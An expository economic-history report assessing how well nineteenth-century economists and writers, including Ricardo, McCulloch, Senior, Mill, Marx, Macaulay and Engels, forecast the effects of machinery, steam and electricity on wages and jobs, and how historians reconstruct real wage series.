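# How well contemporaries forecast the economic effects of steam, factory machinery and electricity

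## The technologies, the forecasts and how they are compared with outcomes

Between about 1770 and 1930, Britain and then the United States moved much of their work from hand tools, horses and water wheels to factory machines, steam engines and finally electric motors. The change took so long that several generations argued about where it was heading. Economists disputed whether machinery would raise or lower wages, spinners and weavers petitioned about lost work, investors bet on railways, and engineers tried to work out what electric power would do to a factory. For most of the period, these contemporaries, meaning people who made predictions while a technology was still spreading, had no official statistics on national income or unemployment to check their predictions against. Economic historians have since reconstructed many of the missing numbers, so we can now assess how good the predictions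 were.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

Economists call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of the economy, that they keep improving, and that they prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. The idea is fairly recent. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, wrote of "general purpose engines" and used the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, as one of two cases. The present name spread after a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg.

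Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey list six characteristics of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as electricity did with transformers and transmission lines. It makes other inventions possible, and some of those change social and political life as well as industry. It has no close substitute and has many applications. It also starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses. The factory motor is an example of one invention leading to others. Once each machine had its own motor, owners no longer had to put the machines that used the most power next to a central drive shaft. They could arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, which helped prepare the way for Ford's assembly line.

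The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the class of general-purpose technologies is very useful. He objects that the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose in a sense and hardly matters. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has many close substitutes and that the theory allows a single-purpose machine to have large effects. That seems right, but it means that a forecaster cannot tell from the label alone how much growth to expect. Bekar and colleagues give the example of the laser, which hospitals, shops and astronomers all use, and which fitted into the existing economy without great upheaval. Some economists include a long-lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition. Using that definition to judge forecasts would be circular, because the sample would include only technologies with large effects, and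 anyone who had predicted a large effect would appear to have been right.

A spinning machine does one job in one industry, so it is not a general purpose technology by itself. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists "the factory system" alongside steam engines and electricity, and textile machinery falls under that heading. The factory system took shape in the textile mills, and much of the early argument about machinery was about them.

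### A short chronology

Spinning changed first. Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, spun yarn by hand at home, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Nearly all of them were women. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame were commercially viable by the 1770s, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), and the cheap yarn they produced created a boom in hand weaving. The number of hand-loom weavers peaked at close to 250,000 around 1810–20.

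The power loom that ended this boom developed slowly. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, proposed it over dinner in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it, but never made a profitable model. William Horrocks patented the first commercial success in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, his loom passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. Allen attributes its survival to the long hours that factories could run it, the lower pay of the women who worked it, and a new machine that prepared the yarn for weaving. Power looms matched the hand weaver's speed only around 1820. Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 made them faster than hand weavers, and by 1860 they reached about 200 passes a minute.

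James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, when mines were already using older engines to raise water. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reproduces the best available count of horsepower in the British economy, which J. W. Kanefsky compiled:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam as a share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 7% |
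| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 23% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 50% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% |

Steam power did not match water power until sixty years after Watt's patent, and in 1870 mining and cotton textiles still accounted for almost half of steam power. Railways spread faster. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track.

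Electricity went on sale to the public in 1881–82. Godalming Museum's *Godalming & Electricity* describes a station at Godalming in Surrey as the first to offer current to any member of the public. Thomas Edison's company opened a coal-fired station at Holborn Viaduct in London on 12 January 1882, which the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Selected landmarks in power* lists as the first of its kind for public use. His Pearl Street station in New York began service on 4 September, according to the Edison Papers.

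American factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), but steam engines still provided around 80 per cent of driving power at the turn of the century. In Atack and Bateman's horsepower series, from *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, electric motors account for about 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 55 per cent in 1919 and 82 per cent in 1929.

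### The quantities at issue

Most of the forecasts were about output, pay or jobs. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. By Devine's figures, output in American manufacturing rose 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell 5 per cent, so output per hour rose 72 per cent.

Real wages are money wages adjusted for prices. Dividing money wages by the cost of what workers buy, such as food and rent, gives real consumption earnings, which measure living standards. Dividing them by the price of everything the economy produces gives the real product wage. If money wages and the cost of what workers buy both rise 20 per cent, real consumption earnings do not change. If the general price of output rises only 5 per cent over the same years, the real product wage rises 14 per cent. A forecast of stagnant real wages and a forecast of rising real wages could therefore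 both be right if they referred to different measures.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If workers receive £60 million out of £100 million, the share is 60 per cent. It equals the real product wage divided by output per worker, so if output per worker grows 30 per cent and the real product wage grows 10 per cent, the share falls from 60 per cent to about 51.

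Total factor productivity is harder to picture. It is the output growth left over once an economist has accounted for growth in labour, capital and land, and the method of dividing growth up in this way is growth accounting. Crafts uses two inputs for Britain and weights them by their rough shares of income:

output growth = 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth + total factor productivity growth

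Output grew 2.4 per cent a year from 1831 to 1873. Capital contributed 0.90 percentage points of that and labour 0.75, which leaves 0.75 for total factor productivity. This remainder includes better machines, better organisation and any errors in measuring the inputs.

### Direction, size, timing and mechanism

A forecast can be right in one way and wrong in another, so this report compares its direction, size, timing and mechanism separately with what happened. The mechanism is the reason the forecaster gave for the change.

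Suppose a magistrate predicts in 1825 that power looms will cut the number of hand-loom weavers in the county from 10,000 to 2,000 by 1835, because the weavers will take jobs in the new mills. The number falls to 2,000, but not until 1850. It falls because the old weavers stay at their looms until they die, while their children go into other trades. The forecast is right about direction and size, fifteen years too early on timing, and wrong about mechanism. It would have helped a young person decide whether to learn hand weaving, but a builder who relied on it to put up cottages beside the mill for the incoming weavers would have lost money.

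Direction is the easiest part of a forecast to get right. A blind guess between up and down is right about half the time, and in a growing economy, "output will rise" is hardly a forecast. If a quantity keeps growing, as output per worker does, a forecast of its size is meaningful only with a date or a yearly rate, because the quantity will eventually pass almost any level a forecaster names.

How long a technology took to affect the economy depends on the start date chosen, and a general-purpose technology rarely has only one. That choice alone could decide whether a forecast of effects "within a generation" counts as correct. Crafts puts steam's main boost to productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and American electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations. The lag for electricity becomes about 55 years if it is measured from the practical dynamo of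 1867, a date that Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey once stressed and now play down. Economists comparing electricity with later technologies have also used 1894 as the start date.

The mechanism behind a forecast matters most to anyone who wants to learn something about later technologies. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that even an economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and present-day statistical tools could not have foreseen the following century. The data would have come from decades in which nothing comparable had happened. A forecaster who understood why machines would spread might have done better with much worse data.

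### Vague predictions, warnings and famous mistakes

Most old predictions include neither a date nor a number. In 1891 Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia that electric motors might be cheaper than steam even for large users of power, provided the power could come from a distant place where it cost less to produce. Scoring this conditional forecast means checking the condition before the result. The condition held in Connecticut by 1895. Devine describes a dam at Baltic that sent current to a textile mill at Taftville, where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. If a mill without access to cheap power kept using steam, that is not evidence against Bell's forecast. Bell did not say how many factories would switch or by when, so his forecast cannot be tested on size or timing.

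Other predictions were warnings, made by people who hoped to be wrong. Schneider cites a booklet of 1780 that proposed a tax on spinning machines because they were replacing workers. If Parliament had passed a heavy tax and hand spinning had survived because of it, the booklet's warning would now look exaggerated. Social scientists call a forecast self-defeating when people believe it, act on it and so prevent what it describes. To score a warning fairly, we must first find out whether anybody did what it recommended. If nobody did, it counts as an ordinary forecast. The 1780 booklet can be judged this way, and by the 1830s factory spinning had entirely taken over and many parishes were reporting little or no work for women. If somebody did act, the warning may still have been right about the mechanism, and a mild outcome doesn't show that it overstated the size of the effect.

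Confident mistakes make good stories, while correct predictions soon seem obvious, so the famous forecasts include a higher share of errors than forecasts as a whole. The outcomes people remember are also unrepresentative. Schneider notes in *Stranded spinsters* that discussions of lost work focus on hand-loom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators and overlook hand spinners, a larger and earlier group. The spinners were mostly women working at home with simple equipment, and they left fewer records. Some scholars also assumed that they had given up paid work by choice.

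The two kinds of forgetting make each other worse. Anyone who does not know that hundreds of thousands of spinners lost their work will read the warnings of the 1780s as groundless panic and count them among the famous mistakes. The bias could run the other way for other topics, and no one can tell its direction from the anecdotes alone. The better studies that score forecasts avoid this bias by using a fixed rule to choose them before looking at the results.

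### Outcomes are estimates too

Estimates of the outcomes also vary. Devine puts electric motors at 78 per cent of American factory driving power in 1929, while Atack and Bateman imply 82, but the difference is too small to affect the assessment of any forecast worth scoring. The number of spinners who lost their work is less certain. Britain had no national unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider reconstructed the outcome from more than 200 written sources and cannot say exactly how many women ended up without work. Even the number originally employed in spinning is open to argument. Another historian, Craig Muldrew, suggested that it was perhaps 10 per cent of England's population.

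Revisions to the data have undermined old verdicts most in the case of British productivity during the Industrial Revolution. In 1981 Charles Feinstein put total factor productivity growth at 0.2 per cent a year before 1800 and 1.3 per cent between 1800 and 1830. Later work, which Crafts summarises, gives 0.3 per cent for 1780 to 1831 as a whole, where Feinstein's figures would average nearly 0.9. Someone who predicted in 1800 that the new machines would do little for the economy's efficiency over the next thirty years would have looked badly wrong in 1981 and looks fairly shrewd now. More recently, Crafts (2023), in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, finds that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate in the Industrial Revolution and peaked in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Engels' pause is Robert Allen's name for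 the decades of the early nineteenth century when output per British worker rose and real wages barely did. Revising either the output series or the wage series can change the estimated gap between them.

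## What economists argued machinery would do to wages, 1817 to 1867

### Ricardo's first view

In the years after Waterloo, most British economists thought that labour-saving machinery helped workers, apart from the trouble of changing jobs. David Ricardo, the country's leading economist, at first agreed. The third edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821) sets out that view clearly and explains, in the same chapter, why he no longer held it.

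If new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many, some stocking workers must lose their jobs. But the capital that paid their wages still exists, and its owner wants a profit from it, so he will hire workers to make something else. Buyers will appear for the new goods because, as Adam Smith had written, people's desire for clothes and furniture has no limit, unlike their appetite for food. Money wages stay the same while goods get cheaper, so real wages rise.

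Ricardo had been confident that machinery would not harm workers. *Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) quotes an 1815 essay in which he wrote that nobody any longer questioned the tendency of better machinery to raise real wages. In 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he told the Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He wrote in the same spirit in March 1820 to J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist who reviewed for the *Edinburgh Review*. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) quotes his reasoning. If one employer put up a steam engine because it was slightly cheaper than hiring men, and wages then fell, no other employer would gain by copying him. On this view, the fall in wages would stop the machines from spreading.

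### The example of 1821

In the new chapter, "On Machinery", Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 of capital who farms and also makes the other necessities that workers buy. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and implements, his fixed capital. The other £13,000 is circulating capital, a stock of food and necessities that he pays to the workers as their wages for the year. By the end of the year the workers have produced £15,000 worth of food and necessities. The capitalist keeps £13,000 of it for next year's wages and consumes the remaining £2,000, which is his 10 per cent profit. Ricardo called the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce.

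Then, for one year, the capitalist sets half his men to build a machine while the other half carry on as usual.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

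In Ricardo's example, nobody loses a job during the year the machine is built. At the end of that year, however, the store holds only £7,500 of food and necessities. The capitalist takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and implements, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in food and necessities. From then on, the smaller workforce and the machine together produce £7,500 a year, which replaces the £5,500 and gives him his £2,000 again. Ricardo asked what it mattered to the capitalist whether his gross income was £3,000 or £15,000. But 58 per cent of the labour he used to employ is now out of work, and wages have fallen from 87 to 73 per cent of the produce.

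Ricardo said he had been wrong to assume that total income grew whenever the income of landlords and capitalists did. He now thought that total income could fall while theirs rose, so he concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo argued that a machine would hurt workers only if the capitalist paid for it out of the fund for wages, by moving men off the production of food and necessities, and the machine then produced too little to bring gross produce back to its old level. If the machine raised net produce so much that gross produce did not fall, he wrote, every class would gain.

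In Ricardo's example, the capitalist who builds a machine ends up with the same profit as before, so he seems to have no reason to build it. Freni and Salvadori answer this by rebuilding the example with modern production theory. They find that Ricardo's numbers hold exactly if the machine suits only one quality of land and that land is better than the worst in use. The farmer builds the machine because he expects an extra profit. Competition among farmers then turns the extra crop into higher rent, and profits settle back at 10 per cent, so the landlord gains and the workers lose. The workers' loss is smaller if landlords spend their higher rents on luxuries made by labour alone, but rents would have to rise by £8,250 to create as much work as the machine destroys. Ricardo also claimed that the result would be the same for a clothier who installed a machine. Freni and Salvadori think this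 version needs too strong an assumption, because cheaper cloth for workers would normally change the rate of profit.

### How the harm could pass

Ricardo did not think his example described what was happening in Britain. He wrote that he had imagined a sudden discovery to make the principle plain, but that real discoveries come gradually and mostly affect where people put new savings, seldom drawing existing capital away from its present use. He argued that cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more out of the same income each year, and that these savings would "soon" create a fund larger than the produce lost when the machine was introduced. Demand for labour would then be as great as before, and would go on growing.

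Ricardo expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital. As population rose, farmers would have to grow food on worse land, so food would become more expensive and wages would have to rise with it. Machines would not rise in value as much as wages, so employers would put a larger part of each year's savings into machinery. Ricardo still opposed any attempt to restrict machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad, where it would hire no British workers.

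Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, remarks that Ricardo seemed to be on both sides of the question, even within the same chapter. The passages are consistent if the harm comes in the years just after a machine is introduced and the recovery comes later. Ricardo wrote only "soon" and never said how long either period would last, which would have mattered to workers in mid-career.

### Barton's argument or the weavers' distress

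In 1817 John Barton published a pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes, arguing that only circulating capital adds to the demand for labour, so a country could acquire more machines without needing more workers. He put the case to Ricardo by letter. Ricardo rejected it in May 1817, but in 1821, when he changed his position, he quoted Barton's pamphlet with approval.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, infer that events changed Ricardo's mind, since he already knew the argument and had rejected it. They report that hand-loom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, and in August 1819 troops broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester attended by many discontented weavers, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo entered Parliament that year and sat on its committee on the Poor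 Laws, which governed relief for the destitute. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind.

The dates do not fit this explanation well. Sraffa (1951), in *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, traced the change through Ricardo's letters and notes. Ricardo was still defending machinery in March 1820, after the protests and Peterloo, and apparently had not changed his view by 29 November. That autumn he was writing a commentary on a new book by Thomas Malthus, who had quoted Barton. Next to that passage Ricardo wrote that demand for labour depends on the part of capital that pays wages. In another note he asked whether replacing men with horses could help workers even if it raised output. John Mallet, a friend, recorded in his diary that an objection of his own, made at Ricardo's dinner table, had also set Ricardo thinking. The first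 sign of the finished view is in a letter Malthus wrote in March 1821.

So it looks more likely that Barton's argument reached Ricardo a second time, through Malthus, while he was working through the subject line by line. The weavers' distress may have made him more receptive to it. How he came to his view matters if we treat the chapter as a forecast. A generalisation from weaving would have described harm that had already happened. The notes suggest he instead relied on argument, in which case he showed that the harm was possible but said very little about how often to expect it.

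### The replies of McCulloch and Senior

In January 1820 McCulloch wrote that a new machine must at first lower wages. Ricardo wrote to correct him, and McCulloch changed his mind. In March 1821 he told readers of the *Edinburgh Review* that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour. Two months later Ricardo published his third edition, in which he argued the opposite. McCulloch complained that when a famous economist defended an opinion one day and gave it up the next, the public would think the whole subject "a thing of fudge".

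McCulloch considered an invention that cut the price of cotton goods by nine-tenths, so that a tenth of the old workforce could make the old quantity. He argued that the other nine-tenths would not lose their work, because people would buy far more cotton at the new price. Even if they did not, they would spend the money they saved on something else, and the workers would move to the trades that made it, though he allowed that the move would take some time. Karl Marx later called this argument the compensation theory, the name historians use.

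Ricardo and McCulloch argued about machinery by letter in June 1821. Ricardo maintained that low prices do little good if fewer people have wages to spend. McCulloch thought that in a competitive trade the output of cotton could not fall without its price rising, so Ricardo must be describing a monopolist. In later editions of his textbook, McCulloch added that Ricardo's reasoning would allow a capitalist with £10,000 to replace all his men with a machine and be content to make one-eleventh as much cloth as before, just enough to cover his £1,000 profit. He objected that nobody would invest a fortune in an engine on those terms, because a change of fashion might ruin him.

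Ricardo and McCulloch's underlying disagreement was about what allows employers to hire. Ricardo thought it was the stock of food and necessities they had saved to pay out as wages, while McCulloch thought it was customers' spending. If Ricardo is right, cheap cotton cannot put a displaced spinner back to work until somebody has saved enough to support her, whereas on McCulloch's view her new wages come out of what shoppers no longer spend on cotton. Ishii points out that McCulloch also assumed that a competitive market always gets the greatest possible output from its resources, which rules out Ricardo's case from the start.

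Nassau Senior, who had been the first professor of political economy at Oxford, accepted Ricardo's logic but denied that it mattered. His *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) retold Ricardo's example with men instead of pounds. Twenty men produce enough for twenty-six to live on, and the other six make comforts for their master. Ten of the twenty then spend a year building a machine, which with seven men to work it yields enough for only thirteen. The fund for wages halves, and Senior stressed that the cost of building the machine caused this, not its power. If the machine had yielded enough for thirty men, or if the master had built it with the labour that used to make his comforts, wages would have risen.

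Senior did not believe that inanimate machinery had reduced a country's annual output in any recorded case. His evidence was mostly from cotton. British output of cotton cloth for the home market rose from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, while power looms were coming into use. This is good evidence that machines make more cloth, but weaker evidence against Ricardo, who expected output to grow anyway as savings accumulated, and whose example concerned the whole stock of things that workers live on.

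Senior did think that one exception was occurring at the time. Horses eat food that people could eat, so a landowner who replaces tenant families with horses may increase his rent while the land feeds fewer people. Senior described a 500-acre tract that supported fifty families but might feed only thirty families as a single farm with ten families and ten horses. He wrote that such changes were causing much of the distress in Ireland, though he expected better farming to make up for the loss after a short time.

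Senior gave a more exact forecast for ordinary machines than McCulloch had. At Birmingham he had seen a small screw that let one man groove as many corkscrews as sixty men had before. Some corkscrew makers must have lost their work, but every buyer of a corkscrew now had a little more to spend on other people's labour. Workers buy few corkscrews, so the general rate of wages would stay the same. Where a machine makes something that workers do buy, Senior concluded, wages rise in terms of that article but not in terms of anything else. A family that spent most of its income on bread and rent would therefore gain very little from the mechanisation of cotton.

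### An end to growth, or a growing reserve of unemployed

Most of these economists also expected growth to end one day in what they called the stationary state. They reasoned that a rising population has to farm worse land, so each extra bushel of corn takes more labour to grow. Employers must then pay higher money wages to keep their workers fed, and profits fall. When profits are too low to reward saving, capital and population stop growing. Better machines and imported corn could delay this. Ricardo hoped the stationary state was far off, and he supported free trade in corn partly to postpone it. Nobody gave it a date, so later growth could not disprove the prediction.

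In his 1848 textbook, which students used for decades, John Stuart Mill wrote that a country as rich as Britain was always on the verge of the stationary state, in which growth ends. He thought only exports of capital, waste in commercial crises, cheap imports and new inventions held it off. Unlike most economists of his time, he did not mind this prospect, because he thought people could live well without growth if they limited their numbers and shared wealth more fairly. On machinery, he agreed with Ricardo that turning circulating capital into fixed capital must hurt workers for a time, and with Senior that such conversion was rare because new savings paid for most machines.

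In his best-known remark on the subject, Mill nevertheless questioned whether all the inventions made so far had lightened "the day's toil of any human being". He wrote that they had let a larger population live the same life of drudgery and more manufacturers make fortunes. His judgement was about the past, and about toil more than pay. If wages could rise while the working day stayed just as long and hard, both Mill and McCulloch would have been right. Mill blamed population growth and unfair institutions, so he thought machines might still lighten toil if people changed both.

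In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx divided capital into a part that buys machines and materials and a part that pays wages. Competition, he argued, forces each owner to buy more machinery per worker, so the share that pays wages keeps shrinking. Suppose total capital doubles from £100 million to £200 million while the share that pays wages falls from 50 per cent to 30. The amount spent on wages then grows only from £50 million to £60 million. If the number of people looking for work grows by a third over the same period, many will not find it. Marx called these people the industrial reserve army. He argued that in slack times they compete for jobs and hold down the pay of those in work, and that in booms employers can hire them without raising wages much.

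Like Marx, Ricardo had expected demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital. But Ricardo thought that new savings would in time employ the people whom machines had displaced, while Marx thought that new savings would keep displacing more. Marx also attacked the compensation theory of McCulloch's school, which said that machinery released capital to employ the displaced workers elsewhere. He gave the example of a carpet manufacturer who pays 100 workers £30 a year each, then dismisses fifty and spends the £1,500 on a machine. Marx argued that this released no capital, because the £1,500 was now in the machine. Building the machine would employ some people, but fewer than fifty, since the price also covered materials and the machine-maker's profit.

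Marx's prediction is hard to check against wages, because he held that workers' position would get worse as capital grew, whether their pay was high or low. A rise in real wages would not have contradicted it. He would have found it much harder to explain a long period in which the number of unemployed fell while capital grew.

### Macaulay's picture of 1930

In January 1830 Thomas Babington Macaulay, a young essayist about to enter Parliament, reviewed a book by Robert Southey, the Poet Laureate, who believed that manufacturing had made the common people poorer than they had been three centuries earlier. Macaulay had no theory of wages, and his review, *Southey's Colloquies on Society*, answered Southey with history. He then pictured the British Isles in 1930, with fifty million people better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day. Sussex and Huntingdonshire would be richer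 than the richest parts of the West Riding of Yorkshire were in 1830. Farmers would cultivate the mountains to their tops, every house would have machines built on principles not yet discovered, and everyone would travel by rail and steam. The national debt would seem small enough to pay off in a year or two.

He hedged by writing "We prophesy nothing", and by saying that people would think him insane if he predicted all this. He based his argument on the previous century. If someone had told the frightened Parliament of 1720 that by 1830 London would have twice as many people and half the death rate, the members would have taken it for a story out of *Gulliver's Travels*. He added that since 1640 each generation had complained that the cost of government or the public debt would ruin the country, yet it had kept getting richer.

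Macaulay explained this by arguing that individuals, working for themselves, create wealth faster than governments can waste it. He thought the state would help most by keeping the peace, protecting property, making law cheaper and spending little. Workers had shared in the gain because, as he wrote earlier in the review, better machinery had made manufactured goods cheaper and had put within reach of the poorest some conveniences that Henry VIII could not have bought at any price.

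His population forecast was close. He expected the population of Britain and Ireland, then about 24 million, to double, and around 1930 it was about 49 million. His travel forecast failed because he assumed that nothing would replace the newest machine of his day. By 1930 motor buses, private cars and electric trains were carrying millions of people. His forecast of crops on top of Ben Nevis also failed. He was extrapolating, which gets the direction right while a trend lasts but gives no way of telling when it will stop.

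People remembered the passage partly because they wanted it to be true. In December 1930, as America slid into depression, a New York bank published it, and a small North Carolina newspaper, the *Chatham Record*, reprinted it under the headline *Cheer up! Our best times are still ahead of us!* Southey's gloomier book was not revived that winter.

### Engels's revolution and his review of it

Friedrich Engels had spent twenty-one months in England when he published *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). He predicted a commercial crisis in 1846 or 1847 and another in 1852 or 1853. He expected that by the second crisis the English people would have had enough, and that there would be a revolution bloodier than any before it. He wrote that he drew this conclusion "with the greatest certainty" and that prophecy was nowhere so easy as in England.

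Engels thought the crises were the main cause. A manufacturer cannot know how much cloth his rivals have already shipped to a distant market, so in good times everyone ships too much. Prices then collapse, firms fail and mills close until buyers have used up the surplus. Engels thought that this cycle repeated every five or six years and left industry with a permanent reserve of unemployed workers whom it needed only in the busiest months. He was using the phrase "reserve army" more than twenty years before Marx published *Capital*. He also accepted part of the compensation theory, writing that cheaper goods increased sales and that a large part of the displaced workers found jobs again "after long suffering".

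Engels predicted that each crisis would ruin more small employers and push them into the working class, until the workers saw how easily they could take power. He expected foreign competition to speed this up. If nothing changed, he wrote, American manufacturers would outcompete the English within twenty years, and most English workers would then have no work. He mocked McCulloch, who by Engels's account taught that a country as young as America could not compete in manufacturing and should stick to farming.

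In his January 1892 preface to a new English edition of *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, Engels revisited the book's forecasts. He had deliberately left them in the text, and he thought it remarkable that so many had come true.

| What Engels predicted in 1845 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A crisis in 1846 or 1847 that brings the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on grain | Parliament repealed them in 1846; the crash came in 1847 |
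| The same crisis brings the People's Charter, a programme of votes for all men | The Chartist movement collapsed in April 1848; Parliament later passed several of its demands |
| The next crisis in 1852 or 1853 | The next crisis came in 1857 |
| A crisis every five or six years | Engels corrected this to ten years for 1842 to 1868, with stagnation after 1876 |
| American competition defeats English industry within twenty years | Engels declared the English monopoly broken in 1885, after forty years |
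| A revolution by the time of the second crisis | There was no revolution |

Engels was largely right about the direction of American competition, more so than McCulloch, but he admitted that he had expected it too soon. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in the year he named, but before the crisis that he expected to force their repeal. Of these forecasts, only the revolution, which he had been surest of, failed outright.

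Engels argued that the French workers' rising of 1848 had frightened the English lower middle class away from Chartism. Free trade, gold discoveries, railways and steamships then gave English manufacturers twenty years of enormous growth, in which the workers shared. By his account, factory hands and the strong craft unions gained permanently, but most other workers gained only for a while, because new machines and migrants from the countryside kept replenishing the pool of unemployed. He wrote that the workers' share in this growth was why England had had no socialism since Robert Owen's movement died out, and he expected socialism to return as England's industrial monopoly ended. In 1885 he quoted Inglis Palgrave, who had told the British Association two years earlier that the country might be entering the "non-progressive state". By 1892 Engels could point to new unions of unskilled workers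 in the East End of London as a sign that he had been right.

Engels's account is partly fair, since new export markets did postpone the competition he foresaw. But it also moves the revolution to an unstated future date, so nobody could check it. *A Communistic Prophet*, a review in The Spectator (1892), was less forgiving and suggested that "The Vanity of Prophesying" would be a better title for the book. The reviewer and Engels also disagreed about what had happened to pay. Engels held that most workers were as poor and insecure as in the 1840s, while the reviewer believed that wages had probably never risen so much in so short a time.

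## Wage and national income series and the dispute over Engels' pause

Engels and the reviewer for The Spectator disagreed in 1892 about whether most workers' pay had risen since the 1840s. Economic historians now agree with the reviewer that it had, at least for the average worker. They still disagree about pay in the half-century before Engels published his book in 1845. By one estimate British workers could buy 12 per cent more in 1840 than in 1780, and by another 46.5 per cent more. Output per worker rose by about 39 per cent over the same years. Depending on the estimate, workers either missed most of the gains from industry or received all of them, and some of the verdicts on the economists' forecasts change as well.

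### How historians build a real wage series

To build a real wage series, a historian needs money wages, the number of days people worked, a way of averaging across different kinds of workers, and the cost of a basket of goods. The records are thin for all four.

Most historians have used day rates because account books contain so many of them. A day labourer may appear in the books on every working day, while a servant on a yearly contract appears once a year. To estimate annual earnings, historians multiply the day rate by the number of days worked, which was rarely recorded. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, criticise the usual assumption of 250 days, which amounts to a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. For the Industrial Revolution, the historian Hans-Joachim Voth has estimated as many as 330 days. At 2 shillings a day, a labourer would have earned £25 in 250 days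 and £33 in 330.

Humphries and Weisdorf avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to English men on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850, leaving out managers, specialists and anyone in London. Many of these men received food and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the food and lodging at the price of Allen's standard basket, which included 2,500 calories a day, linen, candles, lamp oil, fuel and rent. By about 1850 cash made up 70 per cent of the men's pay, so this estimate matters less for the Industrial Revolution than for the Middle Ages.

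They then assumed that a labourer paid by the day earned about as much in a year as a servant, because otherwise men would have moved from one kind of contract to the other. Dividing the yearly income by the day rate gives the number of days a labourer must have worked, which rises from fewer than 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. The assumption is a strong one, because a servant had secure work all year while a day labourer might find nothing in winter, so employers may have had to pay a higher rate for casual work. Humphries and Weisdorf tried a premium of 5 per cent for day labourers after 1700, and the trend hardly changed.

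The choice of basket matters just as much. Suppose a family's money income rises 40 per cent while food prices rise 30 per cent, rents double and clothes prices halve. If the family spends 70 per cent of its budget on food, 10 per cent on rent and 20 per cent on clothes, its cost of living rises 21 per cent and its real income 16 per cent. If it spends 60 per cent on food, 10 per cent on rent and 30 per cent on clothes, its cost of living rises only 13 per cent and its real income 24 per cent. Few budgets survive from this period, so a historian can choose either set of weights in good faith.

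Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, trace the gap between the lowest and highest estimates to this step. The lowest comes from Charles Feinstein and the highest from Gregory Clark, an economic historian who thinks workers gained most from industrialisation. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared their price indices item by item, accepted some of Clark's changes, rejected many others, and built a new index from the best parts of both. The result was much closer to Feinstein's index.

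House rents illustrate the difficulty. Clark took his rents from new lettings of property owned by charities, while Feinstein used the assessed value of all houses. The two methods give almost the same increase from 1770 to 1860. But new rents rise before old ones during inflation, so Clark's are well above Feinstein's around 1800, during the wars with France. A comparison that starts in 1800 and relies on new lettings makes workers look too poor at the start and exaggerates their later gains.

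A national average of wages also depends on how much weight a historian gives northern cotton workers relative to southern labourers. Crafts and Mills report that real pay stagnated in the south of England and grew significantly in the north. They point out that Allen's older series of day wages has no upward trend between 1570 and 1850, because it covers London builders, who did not share in the north's prosperity.

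Living standards also depend on the income of the whole family, not only on one person's wages. Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) covered both men and women in manual work, and adjusted their earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Humphries and Weisdorf, whose series covers only men, found that before the nineteenth century a man's wages could not keep a wife and three children at a respectable level. Families needed other earnings, and hand spinning had been one of the main sources. Men's wages could therefore rise while a family that had lost its spinning income became poorer.

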